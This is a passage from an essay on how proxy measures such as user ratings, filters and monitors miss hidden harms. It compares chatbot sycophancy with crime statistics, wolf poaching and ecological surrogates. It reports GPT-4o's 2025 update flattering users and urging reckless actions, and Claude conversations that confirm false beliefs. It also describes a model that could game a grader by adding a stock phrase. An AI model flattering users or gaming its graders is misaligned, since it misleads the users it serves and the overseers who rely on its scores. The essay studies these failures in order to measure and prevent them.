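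In the adversarial form, the other party may be an attacker or an employee. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. A more ordinary example is staff who leave incidents out of the records because they fear the consequences.

By this definition, the injury rate at Texas City was mostly not a case of Goodhart's law, because there was probably never much of a relationship between falls and explosions to destroy.

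### When more optimization does damage

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Past some point, optimizing a measure further is useless in the weak form, which a company could tolerate, and harmful in the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

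A made-up example shows why rare, large errors matter. Suppose that user ratings are roughly right for 999 replies in 1,000, but the other reply gets an enormous rating because it praises the user extravagantly. A system that picks the highest-rated of 10 replies will pick one of these flattering replies about 1% of the time. If it picks from 5,000 replies, it will do so about 99% of the time. The ratings of the chosen replies will look excellent even if the flattering replies are no better than average, or do harm by encouraging users to do something reckless.

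Training can improve an indicator while harm grows, even if neither the model nor the company intends to cheat. It makes highly rated replies more common, regardless of why they were rated highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

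OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release. (Sycophancy is the usual term in AI research for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.)

| Check | What it found or covered |
|---|---|
| Tests on stored questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
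| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None |

The expert testers did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company chose to rely on good figures over the vague unease of some testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

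The update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was the company's own early assessment, and it does not establish how much each change contributed.

Another reason the A/B test was a poor safeguard is that OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If the model had learned in training to win approval by flattery, the flattery would also have raised its ratings in the test.

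A company can learn little about harm from an average rating, as two hypothetical updates show. Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations, 40% of conversations with a wrong answer and 90% of conversations in which the chatbot flatters them.

| Update | Change in conversations | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Wrong answers fall from 10% to 5%, replaced by ordinary conversations | +2 points |
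| More flattery | 20% of conversations change from ordinary to flattering | +2 points |

The company would see the same improvement from both updates. A larger A/B test would measure the two points more precisely but still would not distinguish the updates.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

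### How users rate distorted conversations

The GPT-4o episode involved one update at one company, and OpenAI did not publish the ratings. Sharma and colleagues have more systematic evidence from Claude. The same project found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

The researchers graded two other kinds of potential harm on the same scale from none to severe. In value judgement distortion, users hand their moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether they are good people. In action distortion, users let the chatbot make personal decisions for them or write messages that they send unchanged. Severe cases of each were rarer than severe reality distortion but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

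About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average rating for the whole product would mostly reflect conversations in which this harm is rare.

Reality distortion most often arose when the chatbot agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and the user then built on its agreement. Outright invention was an uncommon source. Ratings probably work so badly here because a user who asks for confirmation and gets it has no reason to complain.

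Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with any of the three kinds of distortion received above-average approval, and this held across topics. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The data therefore show that distortion is correlated with approval, but don't prove that it causes the approval.

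The researchers also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had taken effect. Approval was above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret. This suggests that ratings reflect this kind of harm only once the user has recognised it.

Some of that contrast follows from how the researchers found the cases. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and distorted actions partly by remarks such as "I regretted it instantly". Users who make the first kind of remark will tend to approve of the conversation more than users who make the second. Neither group's ratings show how someone would rate the chatbot after losing a job or a marriage six months later, because users usually give their ratings long before then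 and are not asked again.

### A rising trend among rated conversations

Potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations during 2025 and increased sharply around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause.

The rates may have risen because people had fewer ordinary faults to rate. Suppose 50 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about basic errors and five involve distortion. If a better model halves the errors, 75 rated conversations remain, and the share with distortion rises from 5% to 6.7% although there are still only five. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics. But the users who give ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles.

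Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to predict human preferences would favour distortion. Such preference models supply the reward in much chatbot training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate test prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They then generated 32 replies to each prompt. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best from larger and larger groups of these. Picking from larger groups did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

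This result is less alarming than the user ratings alone. A reward that combines several kinds of judgement may be much less likely to encourage flattery than raw user approval, which fits OpenAI's account of a main reward signal that kept flattery in check. But the preference model did not reliably discourage disempowering replies either. The prompts were also artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in normal use.

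### What user ratings are good for

Few other indicators can match the advantages of ratings, which cost almost nothing, arrive within hours, and come from the person who knows what the request was meant to achieve. The random audit described earlier took more than 2,400 hours of reading to find 25 harmful conversations. In the same time, a company could collect ratings on several new versions of its product.

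User ratings are also valid indicators of some faults. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A programmer whose code doesn't run will notice within minutes, and so will someone who asked for a table and got an essay. When users quickly recognise a fault and dislike it, a fall in negative ratings is decent evidence of improvement, provided the same kinds of people keep rating.

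OpenAI also watched user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the GPT-4o release, before it decided that the model was not behaving as intended. The company does not say how much this feedback contributed to that decision.

A thumbs-down should therefore be treated as a sign of a possible fault, but a thumbs-up should not count as evidence that a conversation did no harm. A provider could have someone read a random sample of highly rated conversations about health or relationships. This is a sensible place to check whether flattery is raising the ratings, although the sample can't show how common flattery is across the whole product.

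### Measuring flattery itself

Developers can instead measure flattery directly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published a more detailed method, including the instructions they gave their grading models, so that other developers could compare their own products. Their scale for reality distortion rates flattering the user or letting a minor error pass as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

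This kind of grade has a clear advantage over a thumbs-up because it doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. But a company that trains its models to improve the grade will face Goodhart's law again. In the test with 360 prompts, a related grader sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

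## Independent counts and direct measurement

A company that defines a harm, grades it and publishes the result can repeat one mistake at every step. A second source can reveal the mistake only if it picks up cases that the first one misses. If the chatbot's provider bought another filter that looks for explicit dangerous requests, both filters would miss nearly all of cause B, and their close agreement would be very weak evidence that their counts were accurate. A survey that asks people what has happened to them would also miss cases, but probably different ones.

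### Police records and victimization surveys

*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) describes the two ways the United States counts crime. The FBI collects police records of fatal and nonfatal crimes. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of people about nonfatal crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. The survey therefore includes crimes the police never heard about, but only the police records include murders, because murder victims can't be interviewed.

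The survey also asks whether anyone told the police, which gives an estimate of the detection rate for each offence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* has the latest full set of these estimates.

| Offence, 2024 | Share that victims said the police knew about |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% |
| Simple assault | 40% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 24% |

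A robbery is about three times as likely as a rape to be reported to the police. If robberies fell by 100 and rapes rose by 200, the police would hear of 25 fewer crimes even though 100 more had occurred.

The survey also has gaps. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the response rate fell below 50% in 2024 for the first time. It was about 40% among people aged 18 to 24, who are usually the most frequent victims. The survey also misses crimes that people choose not to mention, such as domestic violence.

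Some crimes are missing from both sources for the same reason. A woman who is afraid to tell the police about her partner may also be afraid to tell an interviewer, especially if he is in the next room. The 24% reporting rate for rape and sexual assault is then too high, because it is a share of only the crimes that victims disclosed to interviewers. If every victim who went to the police told the interviewer, but only 60% of the others did, a measured rate of 24% would correspond to a true rate of about 16%.

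Sampling error is another problem, since serious violence is rare in any one year. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, Asher notes that the 2024 estimate for violent crime was unusually imprecise and not statistically different from 2023's. The share of violent crimes, excluding simple assault, that victims reported to the police jumped from around half to over 60% in 2024. Victims may have become more willing to call the police, or the sample may have been unusual.

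CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports that, in preliminary figures for 2025, aggravated assault fell 31% in the survey and 7.2% in the FBI's data, while robbery fell 27% and about 18.5%, respectively. Both sources show a decline, which makes a real decline much more believable than either would alone, but the size of the decline differs between them. If both figures for aggravated assault were exactly right and covered the same crimes, the share reaching the police would have risen from 69% to about 93% in one year. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the figures is probably far from the true value.

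In January 2025, the survey also fully adopted a redesigned questionnaire meant to help people recall more incidents, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*. Better recall should raise the count, so the redesign is unlikely to explain the fall, but changing methods in the same year makes the comparison less certain.

### Following wolves with radio collars

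Surveys depend on victims who can answer. Wildlife biologists avoid this problem by marking live animals and following them until they die. Because the marked animals are listed from the start, researchers know when one is missing, which they can't tell from a carcass count. The photographs of right whales also let researchers notice missing animals.

In *Shoot, shovel and shut up* (2011), Liberg, Chapron and colleagues used this method to estimate how many wolves people kill illegally in Sweden and Norway. Between December 1998 and April 2009, they put radio collars on 104 wolves, 10% to 15% of the population. They confirmed 26 deaths, five of them (19%) from poaching. But poachers have good reason to destroy the collar and hide the body, so the researchers also looked at wolves that had vanished.

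They classed a missing wolf as probably poached if it met three conditions:

1. The signal stopped suddenly, with more than half of the battery's expected life remaining.
2. At least two searches by aircraft, over an area much larger than the wolf's territory, found no signal.
3. The wolf had held a territory, and repeated tracking in snow and DNA from droppings showed that it was no longer there.

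Sixteen wolves met all three criteria. Liberg and colleagues added two others because police reports confirmed that people had tried to poach wolves. They called these 18 cases *cryptic poaching*. For every other wolf whose signal was lost, they treated its fate as unknown from that day on.

The 18 wolves could still have been alive somewhere or have died of something else, so Liberg and colleagues tested the figure against a separate record, the yearly census. They used a population model with the same kind of bookkeeping as for the right whales. They entered the death rates for known causes from the collars, let the rate of hidden deaths take any value from zero to 100%, and found the rate that best fitted ten years of population growth.

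| Chance that a wolf dies in a year | From the collars | From the population model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, traffic and legal killing | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Confirmed poaching | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Cryptic poaching | 8.5% | 10.3% |

By the model's estimates, poaching caused 51% of all wolf deaths, and 69% of the poaching was cryptic. The population grew from 74 to 263 over the decade. In a simulation without poaching, it reached 990.

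The agreement between 8.5% and 10.3% is weaker support than it appears, because the model's figure has a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. The census can show that some deaths are not explained by known causes, but it can't measure them precisely. To check that the method doesn't find hidden deaths where there are none, Liberg and colleagues gave the model a simulated population without cryptic poaching. It estimated a rate of 2.3%, close to zero.

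The census also can't show what caused the shortfall. If the biologists had systematically undercounted the living wolves, or if many had emigrated, the shortfall would still have been counted as poaching in the model. None of the 18 wolves was found again, and Liberg and colleagues consider both explanations unlikely because they tracked the population intensively and confirmed only one emigration in the decade.

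### The dispute over missing wolves

Gert Ragnarsson, who reviewed the Swedish research for a hunters' association in 2024, accepts that many territorial wolves disappear each year but thinks most of them die in fights with other wolves. Sand, Liberg and Andrén (2024) reply in *Svar till Gert Ragnarssons rapport* that a fight doesn't stop a radio collar from transmitting. They had recovered 15 collared wolves that died of natural causes, including two killed by other wolves and one that had drowned about ten metres down in a lake.

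They also argue that fights between wolves, a leading cause of death in Yellowstone National Park, should be rarer in Scandinavia. Yellowstone had 6 to 18 times as many wolves for the same area.

The point about collars is the strongest part of the reply, and the comparison of totals is less convincing. Sand and colleagues compare 34 illegal killings of collared wolves (36 elsewhere in the reply) with two deaths in fights. But 26 of the 34 are probable cases, mostly wolves that vanished, and Ragnarsson disputes those. The eight certain cases still outnumber the two deaths in fights, though such small numbers can't show how the missing wolves died.

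American researchers have a similar argument but agree less about the facts. Treves (2025), in *Uncertainty and precaution in hunting wolves twice in a year*, writes that 25% to 50% of collared wolves disappeared in four US populations, and that collar failure explains at most 13% to 14%. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to his opponents, that allowing for cryptic poaching would raise Wisconsin's yearly death rate only from 24% to 25%.

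In a reanalysis also titled *Uncertainty and precaution in hunting wolves twice in a year*, Stauffer, Olson and colleagues (2024) use population growth to argue against Treves. They find it implausible that a population could grow by 13% a year while 46% of its wolves died. They also tested a forecast by Treves and a co-author for spring 2022. It rose from 500 wolves to 911 when they replaced the original assumptions with their own, which included a death rate of 25%. The state's estimate was 972.

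This would be good evidence if both sides trusted the state's estimate, but Treves does not, and says the state has never published the raw data behind it. In Scandinavia, according to Sand and colleagues, two research groups using partly different methods get nearly the same number of living wolves. The cause of the disappearances is disputed in both places, but in Wisconsin the check on the total is disputed too.

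Disagreement about missing animals also affects policy. Liberg and others reported in 2020 that fewer wolves disappeared when the authorities allowed more legal killing, which would support legal hunts. In a 2020 letter, *Modelling concerns confound evaluations of legal wolf-killing*, Treves and two co-authors point out that the yearly numbers of disappearances and legal kills rose together, with a correlation of 0.69 over 17 years. The relationship turned negative only after Liberg and others adjusted for population size, and the letter's authors argue that this method of adjustment can produce a negative slope even from random numbers. Population growth could also explain why the raw numbers rose together, so neither the raw correlation nor the adjusted slope shows how legal killing affects poaching.

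### Following a panel of AI users

A panel of people who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about their lives for months is the AI equivalent of collared wolves. Researchers could link each person's chats over time, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with Anthropic's data. They could also learn about events the person never mentioned in a chat, such as losing a job.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI came close to this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it and answered questionnaires measuring loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent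 on it and less sociable with others.

The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The trial can't show how they would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one. Four weeks is also a short time to study a belief that grows over months.

A panel also has to be large. Suppose 1,000 users of the hypothetical chatbot join a panel, and each has ten conversations a week. If they are typical users, about nine of their 10,000 weekly conversations would involve cause B, and those nine might come from only two or three people.

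People who volunteer to share their conversations may well not be typical. Someone who knows that researchers will read a conversation may hold back, and a person who suspects that colleagues are spying on him is unlikely to sign up. Wolf researchers have found that marked animals can differ from unmarked ones in either direction. *Mismeasured mortality* cites a study in Alaska's Brooks Range in which unmarked wolves died at a rate at least 15% higher than their marked pack-mates, and another around Denali National Park in which marked wolves were legally killed more often.

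Like wolves whose signals stop, people who drop out of the panel may have been harmed more often than those who stay. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 20 of the 1,000 people in a year. If half of those 20 leave the panel but only a tenth of the others do, 892 people remain, of whom ten were harmed. The researchers would report that 1.1% were harmed, when the true figure is 2%. They could reduce the error by asking each person at the start for permission to contact a relative if that person stops responding.

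### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

A provider that can't follow people can still estimate how many harmful conversations occur by comparing two lists of cases. Suppose reviewers confirm 135 harmful conversations that the filter flagged in a week and 60 that users reported, with eight on both lists. If harmful conversations are equally likely to be reported whether or not the filter flags them, the share of reported conversations that it also flagged, 8/60 or 13.3%, estimates its detection rate. Dividing 135 by that rate gives an estimated total of about 1,010 harmful conversations that week.

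Statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version of this calculation, which is less biased when the overlap is small and still gives an answer when it is zero. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For the chatbot, this gives 136 × 61/9 − 1, or about 921. The true number is 1,000, so the estimate is within 8% even though the provider knows of only 187 cases.

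The result depends heavily on the overlap.

| Conversations on both lists | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,073 | 883 |
| 8 | 921 | 260 |
| 24 | 331 | 45 |

One would expect an overlap of 24 if users, like the filter, mostly notice explicit cases. Suppose 25 of the 60 reports concern cause A and 35 concern cause B. At the filter's detection rates of 90% and 5%, about 22 of the 25 and two of the 35 will be on both lists. Users would then be reporting a quarter of the harm from cause A and only 4% of the harm from cause B.

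The estimate of 331 is much too low, yet its standard error is less than a fifth of the better estimate's. The formula for the standard error assumes that the lists are independent, so it doesn't include the error caused by their dependence. A provider that didn't know the true number would probably trust the less accurate estimate.

An overlap can also be too small. If the filter interrupts a conversation with a warning, the user may see no need to report it, and the two lists will share fewer cases than they would by chance. Poor record keeping has the same effect. If staff fail to match the records for four of the eight conversations that appear on both lists, the estimate rises from 921 to 1,658.

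The provider can do better by making a separate estimate for each cause. For cause A, 90 flagged cases, 25 reports and an overlap of 22 give an estimate of about 102, against a true 100. For cause B, 45 flagged cases, 35 reports and an overlap of two give 551, which is too low. With one fewer shared case, the estimate would have been 827. After ten weeks, the lists might contain 450 flagged cases and 350 reports with 17 in common, for an estimate of about 8,790 against a true 9,000. This works because the two sources are independent within each cause here. In practice, the most blatant cases of cause B would probably be the easiest for both users and the filter to notice.

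If the provider knows that both sources favour the same cases, it can still use the estimate of 331 as a rough minimum, which is nearly twice the 171 separate conversations on the two lists. But the provider can't calculate from two lists how many cases had no chance of being on either one, so it needs a random audit to find out.

### OpenAI's two comparisons

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

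OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Because the conversations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the count. If the method wrongly flagged just one ordinary user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The true number could also be higher than 1.2 million if the method missed people who hint at their plans without stating them.

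The estimates are also closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, and Mengesha and colleagues used them that way. They count people who may be in danger when they use ChatGPT, some of whom it may help, rather than people it has harmed. An independent survey could test the exposure figure by asking a random sample of users whether they had discussed suicide with a chatbot. The survey would also miss some cases, but for different reasons than software that reads messages.

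OpenAI's other comparison, from March 2026, checked an automated monitor's results against problems that its own staff had reported. Such a comparison can expose a bad monitor, since any reported problem that the monitor missed is a definite failure, but it is much weaker evidence that a monitor is good. If a monitor flagged all of 20 reported problems, its detection rate for problems of that kind could still be as low as 86%.

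The words "of that kind" matter more than the 86%, because staff tend to report behaviour they happen to see and find strange, and a monitor may flag the same behaviour because it is strange. Subtle problems could be missing from both lists, as cause B is in the example. A high match would be excellent evidence if staff reports were a random sample of all the problems, but they aren't. OpenAI could get closer to a random sample by asking staff to examine randomly chosen records without seeing the monitor's conclusions.

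### Showing that the AI caused the harm

Hospital records and death certificates have an advantage over every source inside an AI company, because doctors and officials create them for purposes unrelated to AI, and training a chatbot doesn't change how they do it. They record the harm itself, often months after the conversation. But they seldom include whether the patient used a chatbot, and psychotic episodes occurred long before chatbots existed, so the records alone usually can't show how many episodes chatbots caused.

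To find an effect, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Suppose one non-user in 1,000 goes to hospital with a psychotic episode each year, and heavy chatbot use raises this to 1.3 in 1,000. A study would need about 200,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No panel of volunteers is likely to be that large, so someone would have to link company accounts to medical records.

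Linking these records would create a file of people's most private conversations and diagnoses. An independent body could match the records and release only totals, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. Users can also agree to donate their own transcripts, but the former partners and colleagues they write about have not consented. Given these risks, I expect few countries would permit such a study without individual consent.

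Even 400,000 linked records would leave doubt about whether chatbot use causes psychosis, since someone in the early stages of psychosis may start talking to a chatbot all night. Random assignment would remove that doubt. Companies already randomly assign users to old and new versions in A/B tests, so an outside body could compare the two groups' later medical outcomes. The comparison would show whether the new version was more dangerous than the old one, which a company needs to know before a release, but not how dangerous either version was.

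Surveys need no such records and could include people who have never used a chatbot, but they miss users who don't know anything is wrong. Someone who still holds a false belief that a chatbot confirmed would presumably say the chatbot had been helpful. A survey could also ask people about a spouse or parent. Relatives will miss many things that a filter catches, but they may notice that someone has stopped going to work.

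### The ecologists' dispute about indicator species

Direct measurement is expensive in ecology too, and ecologists have argued for years about whether to use surrogates instead. Many conservation programmes track one species and treat it as a sign of how others are doing. In 2011, David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens argued that ecologists should generally directly measure what they want to know about instead of relying on indicator species. Defenders of surrogates reply that nobody can afford to count everything, and that some surrogates have passed tests.

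Lindenmayer and Likens later took part in a test themselves, published as *An Empirical Assessment and Comparison of Species-Based and Habitat-Based Surrogates* (Lindenmayer, Barton and colleagues, 2014). It used 30 years of data on tree-dwelling marsupials in the forests of south-eastern Australia to compare two ways to predict the numbers of greater gliders and mountain brushtail possums at a site. One was to count Leadbeater's possum, an endangered species that officials already use to guide forest management. The other was to count large old trees with hollows, where nearly all these animals nest.

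The researchers made eight comparisons, using four sets of surveys and two target species. When each predictor was tested separately, the number of hollow trees was statistically significant in all eight, while Leadbeater's possum was significant in only one. The possum lost its apparent value as a surrogate once the researchers took the trees into account. Possums and gliders probably tend to occur in the same places because both depend on hollow trees, even though the presence of one is not much help in predicting the other.

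Trees were also easier and cheaper to count. To count the animals, observers had to watch every hollow tree on a site at dusk, but they could survey the trees in daylight and return to them years later. These findings are evidence against the indicator species, but they also support using a different surrogate, the trees. The trees may have done better because the animals need them, although the strength of the relationship varied over the years. The comparisons are mostly between sites, so they don't establish that protecting a given number of trees would save a given number of animals.

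The second test covers many more surrogates. Mellin, Delean and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Biological Surrogates for Predicting Patterns of Marine Biodiversity*, collected 264 tests from 20 studies of sea life. In about half of the tests, researchers identified animals only to a broad group, such as a family, and used those groups to predict patterns at a finer level, such as species. This saves work, because marine species are numerous and often hard to tell apart.

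| Steps between the surrogate and the target | Average share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| 1, such as genus to species | 0.61 |
| 2, such as family to species | 0.43 |
| 3, such as order to species | 0.29 |
| 4, class to species | 0.25 |

On average, surrogates did worse the further they were from the target, but results varied widely between levels. Across a single step, genus predicted species with an R² of 0.91, while class predicted order with only 0.19. Family predicted species with an R² of 0.78 across two steps. A biologist could therefore save money by identifying specimens only to family, with a fairly small loss of accuracy, but could not learn much from classes. Mellin and colleagues also found that predicting one group from another at the same level, such as one family of animals from another, was less likely to beat chance than using a broader group to predict its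 own members.

The two tests support both the defenders' claim that some surrogates work and Lindenmayer and Likens's doubts about using one species to represent others. A provider that judges gradual harm by counting explicit dangerous requests is doing something similar to predicting one family from another. A rough count of conversations in which the chatbot endorses any doubtful belief would be a closer surrogate, though someone would still have to check how well it predicts the severe cases.

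Money that conservationists spend on measurement can't go to protecting animals. In *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues report that some institutions spend nearly half their budgets on monitoring. In the formal studies they reviewed, this spending rarely did more for conservation than the same amount spent on direct action. They accept that monitoring has other uses, such as raising public awareness, and that evaluating an action requires knowing what would have happened without it. For everyday decisions, however, they suggest that managers can stop collecting data once more data is unlikely to change what they do. If a chatbot's provider has found 20 cases of cause B in an audit and would retrain the model whether the weekly total is 700 or 1,100, it should start retraining before paying for a more precise estimate.
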